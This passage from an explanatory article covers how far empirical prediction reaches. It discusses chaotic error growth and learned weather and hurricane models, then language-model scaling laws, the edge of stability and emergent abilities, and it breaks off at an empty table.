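But the networks' training records already reflect a good deal of physics. Most of the networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by running a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The model supplied values where there were no measurements. Today's leading networks also take the starting state of each new forecast from a physics-based system. Their results therefore show how well a network can forecast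 using data that physical theory helped produce, but they do not show that the theory is unnecessary.

### Error growth and the two-week limit

In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 instead of the stored value, 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. Systems that amplify small differences like this are called chaotic.

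Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and the error doubles every two days. The error is 0.2 degrees after two days, 0.8 after six and 6.4 after twelve. If two days picked at random from the same season typically differ by about 6 degrees, then by day twelve the forecast is no better than a random day from that season in the archive. Halving the initial error adds only two days of useful forecasts. Extending useful forecasts from 14 days to 28 would require reducing the initial error by a factor of 128.

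In 1969, Lorenz argued that errors at small scales, such as those of a single cloud, grow faster than errors at large scales, so each further reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by less. If the first halving of the error adds two days and each later halving adds half as much as the one before, all the halvings together add less than four days, and a forecast that is good for 12 days could never reach 16. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which errors have a fixed doubling time and better instruments could extend the forecast without limit.

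The numbers in this example are invented, but the atmosphere's limit seems to be of the same order. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), report that in physics-based simulations tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) reports that physics-based forecasts lose accuracy after roughly the same time, though this varies with the weather pattern and the quantity forecast.

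Climate averages stay predictable for much longer. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on 10 July three years from now, but July will be warmer than January. The average depends mainly on sunlight, the oceans and the composition of the air, and hardly at all on today's atmospheric conditions. Chaos changes the order in which warm and cool days arrive, but has little effect on how many of each there are over thirty years. Past averages are a reliable guide only while the main influences on climate stay roughly the same. If greenhouse gases increase, average temperatures from the past thirty years will be too low for the next thirty, and someone who has only the old averages cannot tell by how much.

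### How well learned models forecast hurricanes

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's hurricane model. The developers trained it simultaneously on about 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and a table of only about 10 megabytes describing nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model produces an ensemble of 50 or more alternative forecasts, whose spread indicates the uncertainty. The developers settled its design using storms from 2022 and tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025. For each test year, they retrained it only on data up to the end of the previous year, so the test storms were held out of training.

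The table gives the average error in a storm's position five days ahead, for 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Kind | Error at five days |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | learned | 230 km |
| GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model | learned | 335 km |
| ECMWF ensemble | physics-based | 370 km |

The ECMWF ensemble's error reaches 230 km after about 3.75 days, so the new model gives just over 30 hours of extra warning at that accuracy.

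Learned models had been weak at forecasting a hurricane's intensity, meaning its maximum sustained wind speed. Their grid cells are usually about 28 km wide, too coarse to show the strongest winds. Alet and colleagues nevertheless report that their three-day intensity forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised high-resolution model from NOAA. They also scored forecasts of rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. The best existing models scored just under 0.3. Their model scored 0.5, which still means one false alarm or missed event for every correct warning.

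An outside test suggests that training on the cyclone table was responsible for the better intensity forecasts. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined a general DeepMind weather model of the same design that had not been trained on the table. It gave a better probability forecast of the storm's position than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, as ERA5 does, even though DeepMind had trained it further on ECMWF's operational data, which show stronger winds. It did reproduce the tendency for stronger winds to occur with lower central pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83, against −0.88 in the operational data. The training score judged each variable at each place separately, so it did not directly reward getting that relation right.

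The learned models have also done well against the hurricane center's official forecasts, which human specialists prepare from many models. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary analysis of 13 Atlantic storms by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. DeepMind's model had an average track error of 165 nautical miles at five days, against 360 for the main US physics-based model, and it also beat the official forecasts. In the 2026 season, DeepMind's model accurately predicted the intensity of many Pacific storms, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*.

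The comparison with official forecasts gets harder to interpret as forecasters come to rely on the model. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, the center kept its official forecast close to DeepMind's, according to KSL. Physics-based models had first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, but the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, in the area DeepMind's model had predicted from the start. The center's director, Michael Brennan, cited the learned models' record and their greater consistency from one run to the next. One storm is weak evidence, and both the center's science officer and DeepMind have warned against judging a model by a single success.

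In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says DeepMind's model and the center's own blend of several models are among the best-performing aids for forecasting track and intensity. But he says individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists still have to decide which ones to trust for a given storm.

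Blending works because physics-based and learned models tend to make different mistakes. When Alet and colleagues simulated adding their model to the center's averages of existing models, track forecasts improved by 28% on average and intensity forecasts by 6%. At long range, the existing average predicted intensity better than the new model alone. The learned model is now the best single choice for predicting tracks, but forecasters can combine it with other models.

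### Why learned models miss the butterfly effect

Lorenz doubted that past records alone could give good forecasts. The obvious method was to search the records for a day that closely resembled today and see what happened next. One later estimate was that this would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Learned models forecast well with about 40 years, partly because they fit a smooth rule to all the data instead of looking for a single matching day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think there is another reason, which also explains an odd defect.

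Learned weather models lack the real butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started a learned model from several almost identical states and found that the differences grew only slowly. Their 2026 paper tested more models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a limit to prediction. Others showed faster early growth, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise in the computation. Learned models are therefore a poor guide to how far ahead weather can be forecast, since from some of them one would wrongly conclude that better measurements always allow longer forecasts.

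Newer models that produce ensembles do somewhat better. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with the ECMWF ensemble. In all four, errors spread from small to large scales, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, failed most clearly. At a scale of about 400 km, its ensemble began with less than a tenth of the ECMWF ensemble's spread, and its spread remained smaller throughout. All the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021, so the result may not hold for other weather.

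Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both the defect and the unexpected skill to coarse-graining of the training data, which leaves out the small, fast motions through which errors grow quickest. They tested this on Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, which couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design, varying whether the data included the fast variables and how closely the time steps were spaced. Networks trained on only the slow variables at wide intervals forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

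The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a learned model that comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with 1-hour steps. But small errors in the 1-hour version grew much closer to the way the butterfly effect requires. The 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up, but the experiment with Lorenz's equations makes it likely that the missing detail matters too.

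Coarse-graining also made it possible to predict earlier weather from later weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on ERA5 with the order of time reversed, and its predictions were useful for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and the mixing of heat destroy information about earlier states. The network has therefore learned the behaviour of a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere. That system is a good substitute for predicting large weather patterns a few days ahead. When errors are as large as those in ordinary forecasts, physics-based and learned ensembles spread at similar rates.

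### Weather more extreme than the training data

Mill warned against applying an empirical law far outside the circumstances in which people found it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation for hurricanes. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers created artificial gray swans by removing the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model that takes relatively little compute to train.

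Sun and colleagues trained three versions of the model. The first used all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. The second left out every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. The third left out the same amount of data but kept the strong storms, to check whether any failure was simply due to having less training data. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

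The versions trained on strong storms forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms tracked a strengthening storm for about a day, until it neared the 988-hectopascal limit of the training data, and then almost stopped strengthening it. When a forecast began with a storm already beyond that limit, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, warnings based on its forecast would have described a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming.

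The model's other forecasts showed no sign of this failure. It predicted global weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the strongest storms about as well as the full version did. A few very rare storms have almost no effect on an average over the whole planet.

Two further versions were trained without the strong storms of just one ocean basin, the western Pacific for one and the North Atlantic for the other. Both did much better on Category 5 storms in the missing basin than the version trained without any strong storms, and many of their forecasts reached Category 5 pressures. The version without strong western Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of 13 storms there. Training on strong storms from other basins helped because they share the same mechanism, while the many deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics in the training data didn't help. Those systems get their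 energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while hurricanes get theirs from the heat released by condensing water.

Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law that holds approximately in hurricanes, called gradient-wind balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push of pressure, written as the slope of a surface of constant pressure (Z is its height, r the distance from the storm's centre and g gravity). The right side adds the centrifugal effect of the circling wind V and the effect of the earth's rotation, f. The ERA5 storms satisfied this equation, but the forecast storms did not within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model was trained on strong storms. Closer agreement with the equation therefore does not explain the full model's better forecasts, and forcing a model to satisfy it might not improve forecasts of storms unlike those in its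 training data.

A natural test of the same question came in April 2024, when Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned model GraphCast predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. This was not necessarily extrapolation, because similar and heavier storms had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers trained GraphCast further on data that capped the rain in those storms at 30 millimetres but left Dubai's records unchanged, its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 millimetres.

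Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025 with winds of about 185 miles per hour, is probably similar to the Dubai case. DeepMind's model helped the hurricane center forecast a Category 5 storm about three days ahead. Melissa was among the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, but stronger winds had been recorded elsewhere, in Hurricane Patricia, which reached 215 miles per hour off Mexico in 2015.

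The evidence on record-breaking weather covers far more cases. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every instance in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a point on land exceeded its record for that month since 1979. There were 162,751 instances for heat alone, though one heatwave can account for thousands. Most of the learned models they tested were more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based model on ordinary weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was exceeded, as though their forecasts were capped near the most extreme values in their training data.

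Judging forecasts only on days when records were broken could reward a model that predicts too many records. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models on days when the forecasts predicted a record, and the physics-based model still did better. The study's main limitation is that it tested only models that give a single forecast. Such models tend to predict an average of the possible outcomes, which smooths away peaks.

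Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. Training for a whole range of outcomes, they say, avoids the smoothing, and the table of past cyclones makes up for the scarcity of extreme storms. The improvement in intensity forecasts supports both claims. Zhang and colleagues expect that ensemble models will still have trouble with unprecedented events, because these models learn from the same history. The hurricane results don't settle this, because the cyclone table includes storms of the highest category. A direct test would be to remove those storms from the table, retrain the hurricane model and use it to forecast Melissa.

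## The training loss of language models

A language model's pretraining loss is its average error at predicting the next token. The loss falls so regularly as the model and its training data grow that developers can forecast the loss of a very expensive model from a series of cheap ones. This regularity is the best-established empirical law about learned systems. Here people are predicting the behaviour of a neural network, whereas in weather forecasting a neural network makes the predictions.

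The loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about one in seven.

### The formula and an example

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the final losses in one formula:

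L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It is above zero because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty whether a sentence that starts "She ordered a" will go on with "coffee" or "tea". The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps.

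The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the model's size removes about 21% of the size term, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term. The following table applies these constants to two DeepMind models, Gopher and the later Chinchilla. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the two models took nearly the same amount of computation, between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ operations each.

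| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted loss with refitted constants | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03, and its additional data lowers it by almost 0.09. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test this prediction, and it had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of a large collection of test texts. The comparison somewhat favours Chinchilla, because it was trained on over four times as much text, so more of the test passages may have appeared in its training data. The team had also switched to an optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) that lowers the loss on its own. The result is therefore better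 evidence for the direction of the predicted difference than for its exact size.

The constants in the last row of the table come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. Rounding the original b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the original error bars far too narrow, since error bars of that width would have required about 600,000 training runs.

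The two sets of constants give similar losses for both models but imply different optimal model sizes. With a fixed compute budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens, so the best split is where the effects of those two changes on the loss cancel out, at aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which implies that a smaller model trained on more data would have had a lower loss. The refitted constants give 0.028 on both sides. At this scale, the optimal ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the published constants and about 20 under the refitted ones, which is the ratio DeepMind used.

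A formula can predict the loss almost correctly and still give the wrong model size, because the loss changes little near the best split of compute between parameters and training data. According to the refitted formula, a model with 40 billion parameters trained with the same compute as Chinchilla would have a loss only 0.004 higher than Chinchilla's. Errors in the constants that would mislead someone choosing a model's size can therefore matter little for forecasting the loss.

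### The first power laws and the GPT-4 forecast

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported simpler laws. For models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076 when data and training time were plentiful, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N thus lowered the loss by about 5%. Similar laws held for data and computing power, with exponents of −0.095 and −0.050 respectively.

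The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of most details of its molecules. Their laws similarly leave out a network's depth, a form of coarse-graining that they justified by experiment because no theory had predicted it would work.

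These laws predict that loss will approach zero, so they must eventually fail, because natural text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found an earlier limit by comparing two of their laws. One predicted that loss would fall as C^−0.05, where C is computing power. But if computing power were allocated as they recommended, the data would grow only as about C^0.26, and their law for data implied that loss could then fall no faster than about C^−0.03. With enough computing power, the first law would predict a loss below the minimum implied by the second. The two curves crossed at about 9 × 10²³ operations, though this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

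Mill's forecaster who knows only a correlation gets no warning before it fails. Here a second correlation provided one, even though the causes of both were unknown. The warning also came early, since Gopher's training run at the end of 2020 used about two thirds of that amount of computation.

Later studies agreed closely on the exponent for computing power, but only when they used formulas without a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys these studies and finds values near 0.05 almost everywhere, which means that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can reduce the fitted exponent to less than half its proper value. The part of the loss that training can remove therefore shrinks faster than an exponent of 0.05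 suggests.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using such a law to forecast GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here C is computing power and c is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The forecast was for loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that it was highly accurate.

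OpenAI made this forecast in advance, across a factor of 10,000 in computing power. Outsiders cannot repeat it, because OpenAI kept the model's size, data and training method secret and gave no numerical error. The smaller models also used the same methodology as GPT-4, and OpenAI designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales. In effect, it made sure that the law's scope conditions would hold, which made the loss easier to predict.

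### Why two studies gave opposite advice

For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 making the model about 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both about 3.2-fold. For a thousandfold increase in computing power, the model would grow about 155-fold on the 2020 advice and 32-fold on the 2022 advice. Developers mostly followed the 2020 advice, and trained several models with between 175 and 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each. DeepMind tested the two rules by training a model of each recommended size with 10²¹ operations. The smaller model, which followed the 2022 advice and had 2.8 billion parameters, reached the lower loss.

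Both groups had found smooth curves that fitted their own runs. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets and traced the disagreement to three choices: leaving out the computation in the network's last layer, using too long a warmup, and not tuning the optimiser separately for each scale. After they corrected these, their results agreed very well with the 2022 advice.

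The last layer turns the network's internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its size is the vocabulary size times the network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly as the number of layers times the square of the width. In a network with 2 layers of width 128, one of the smallest in the 2020 study, the last layer takes about 16 times as much computation as the rest of the network. In one with 48 layers of width 1,600, it adds about 5%. Leaving it out therefore greatly understates the computation used by small models but hardly changes the figure for large ones.

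A rough calculation shows how much leaving out the vocabulary parameters can change the result. Suppose, following the 2022 advice, that the best amount of data grows in proportion to a model's total parameters. In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are in the layers that handle the vocabulary, and these grow in proportion to the model's width. The remaining parameters grow as the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion to width. Someone who counts only the remaining parameters, N, will find that data grows as the cube root of N and computation, C, grows as N^(4/3), and will conclude that N should grow as C^0.75. For very large models, the same person would find C^0.5. The 2020 study reported an exponent of 0.73. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced the disagreement in networks of only two layers by counting the vocabulary parameters or leaving them out.

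Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. The standard set-up in the 2020 study used 3,000 warmup steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its training would end before the warmup did. Kaplan and colleagues had checked different learning rate schedules and found that they made little difference once training had converged. But their advice was about runs that stop well before convergence, which the check did not cover.

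Hoffmann and colleagues had instead thought that the earlier study's main fault was not matching the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run. This was plausible, because in their own experiments a badly matched schedule clearly raised the loss. But Porian and colleagues used a controlled reproduction to identify which differences between the two studies mattered, and found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential to the 2022 result.

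### Laws fitted to very small models

The dispute left many researchers believing that small models are a poor guide to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main problem is poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked the laws at 67 to 134 million and tested them at 268 million. At each scale, they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate.

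With 4 combinations of settings per scale, no law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated badly, and with 256, the law was accurate. The models followed a regular pattern only at their best settings, which a small search seldom found.

Small models need more searching because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one such combination about 28% of the time for the smallest model and 73% for the larger one. Poor tuning can only raise a model's loss, so the resulting errors do not average out.

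A straight line through two points on a graph of log loss against log model size, one at 4 million parameters and one at 34 million, can be extended to forecast the loss of larger models. If poor tuning makes the smaller model's loss 1% too high, the line slopes down too steeply. The forecast loss is then about 1% too low at 268 million parameters and about 4% too low at 268 billion. By the 2020 law, an error of 4% is nearly as large as the reduction in loss from doubling the model's size.

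Careful tuning reduces this problem but does not remove it. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of runs at 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged when extrapolated further, because their estimates of the floor E varied widely. If the refitted constants for DeepMind's models hold for a model of 34 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, its loss is about 4.2, of which the floor makes up 1.8. For Chinchilla, the floor is 92% of the loss. Small runs therefore give little information about the floor, even though it dominates the forecast for a large run.

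This weakness can leave a practical choice undecided. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs for language models, one that rescales the network's internal values before each block of the network and one that rescales them after. Extrapolation predicted that rescaling after would do better at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own floor, but that rescaling before would stay ahead if the two shared a floor. The researchers preferred rescaling before, which is now standard, because it did better at the sizes they tested and was easier to tune.

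Small experiments remain attractive because they take little compute. If training data grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of that size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million parameters each.

Even perfect tuning would leave some doubt about the form of the law, because several formulas can fit the same runs well and still give different predictions for larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve where their formula implied a straight line, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from their largest. They concluded that at very large compute budgets, the best models might be even smaller than they had recommended. Barkeshli and colleagues object that the formula lacks a strong theoretical basis and often fits worse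 than a neural network used as a general-purpose curve-fitting method. *Skaling* (2026) keeps a formula but combines size and data more like the 2020 study did. On a large public set of training runs, its errors were smaller than those of the 2022 formula both inside and outside the fitted range.

### What researchers know about the causes

Nobody can fully explain why the loss falls as a power law or why the exponents have the values they do. Simon and colleagues list many candidate explanations, most of them based on the structure of the data. They conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

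The most direct attempt concerns the exponent for data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words far back in a text tell a reader less about the next word than recent ones do. Their argument uses two measurements of the text:

- The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β.
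- The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its floor roughly as n^−γ.

With P tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a correlation only if it is larger than this noise, which holds up to a distance of about n* = P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the remaining error comes from the text beyond it. The loss above the floor is then proportional to n*^(−γ), which equals P^(−γ/(2β)). The exponent for data should therefore be γ/(2β), with no parameters fitted to the loss curve.

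For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325. The predicted exponent is therefore 0.185, so ten times the data should remove about 35% of the loss above the floor. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models on increasing amounts of text from each collection, and the measured curves agreed with both predictions within their margins of error.

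This is an advance on curve-fitting, because Cagnetta and colleagues used measurements of the text to predict how the loss would fall. But they could not calculate γ by counting, since there are far too many possible contexts, so they estimated it from the losses of trained language models. Different kinds of model gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests covered only cases in which the amount of data limited performance, and only distances of a few tens of tokens, while leading models handle contexts of over 100,000 tokens. The researchers expect the key assumption about quick learning to fail for shallow networks.

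Power laws in the text may explain the exponents for language, but a model's loss can follow a power law even when its training data contains none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. They connected the points at random so that neither the network nor the walks contained any power law. The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and the amount of data, which fitted much better than an exponential curve. When they trained models on progressively simpler versions of language, the exponent for model size changed steadily while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

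Researchers have got further with another regularity of training, the edge of stability. It concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. When a network trains by plain gradient descent on all its data at once, with learning rate η, the sharpness typically rises and then settles near 2/η. Cohen and colleagues established this pattern in 2021 through experiments on image classifiers of several designs, and the explanation came later.

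The value 2/η can be derived as follows. Suppose the loss near a minimum, along one direction, is λx²/2, where λ is the sharpness and x is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is λx, so each step changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. With η = 0.1, the limit 2/η is 20. At λ = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, and the network approaches the minimum. At λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, so the network jumps back and forth across the minimum in larger and larger steps.

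These jumps would grow forever if the loss were perfectly quadratic. Real losses are not, and in 2022 Damian and colleagues showed that the growing oscillation also pushes the weights towards regions where the loss curves less. The sharpness then drops below the limit, the oscillation dies down, and the sharpness starts to rise again. Simon and colleagues report that later calculations based on this result closely match the path of the weights in experiments. Mathematicians have proved that the sharpness rises in simplified networks, but no one has yet explained why it rises in realistic ones.

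Even this partial explanation shows why halving the learning rate η should double the level at which the sharpness settles. It also shows that the exact value 2/η depends on plain gradient descent. Language models train on small batches of data with more elaborate optimisers, so forecasters can't assume that it holds for them. No comparable calculation gives the new constants of a scaling law when a developer changes the optimiser or the data, so the developer has to run new experiments.

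### What happens when the training method changes

The law largely holds under some changes of data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different collection of web text and on program code, the best model size still grew roughly as the square root of the computing power. Kaplan and colleagues found that moving to a different kind of text added a nearly constant amount to the loss, so a model that improved on one kind also improved on the others. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which better data lowered the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Changing how text is divided into tokens also changes what the loss means, since it is an average per token.

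Over several years, developers change nearly everything about their models, including the architecture, the data, the optimiser and the training after pretraining. Better methods let a model reach the same ability with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the result of a given training run would take one sixth of the computation after one year and about 1/216 after three.

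Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 laws and now chief science officer at Anthropic, also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of these were more capable than every earlier model. Outsiders had usually overestimated the computing power used to train these models, and they could not see how efficiently Anthropic had used it.

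None of this refutes the scaling laws. With the refitted constants, a 2022-style model trained with 10²⁶ operations, divided optimally between model size and training data, would reach a loss of about 1.88, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. That forecast may well be right, but few developers would now train such a model. A scaling law describes how the loss changes as a developer uses more computing power with one method, but it doesn't give a relation between computing power and ability that holds across methods.

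Predicting what a given amount of computing power will achieve in three years therefore requires forecasting research as well as training. The sixfold rate is one basis for forecasting research, but it is a regularity in researchers' past work, and the conditions under which it holds are much harder to state or control than those of a training run. They include how many ideas remain to be found and how much computing power researchers have for experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage could also slow the improvement in methods.

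## From loss to abilities: scores on tests and single questions

Knowing a language model's future loss is not enough to predict whether the model will be able to add, translate or pass a law exam. The loss averages over every token in a text, while a single ability may affect only a few, so a smooth law for the loss need not give a law for any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002. The model would go from failing at sums to mostly getting them right, with no visible change in its loss curve.

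### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

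One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as law, history and mathematics. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

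In the arithmetic results, one model family jumped at about five times the compute of the other, so the scale at which an ability jumps depends on the model family as well as the ability. Wei and colleagues therefore warned against treating this scale as a fixed property of the ability, and thought that better training data might lower it.

Experts also misjudged what larger models would do. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, given one worked example, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design at a similar size. But Google's PaLM, with the same general design as GPT-3, scored above chance once it had 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

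### The choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap, while a score that gives partial credit rises smoothly and predictably.

Suppose a problem takes ten equally hard steps, and a model answers correctly only if it gets every step right. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. The table below shows five hypothetical models, each with half the error per step of the one before.

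| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
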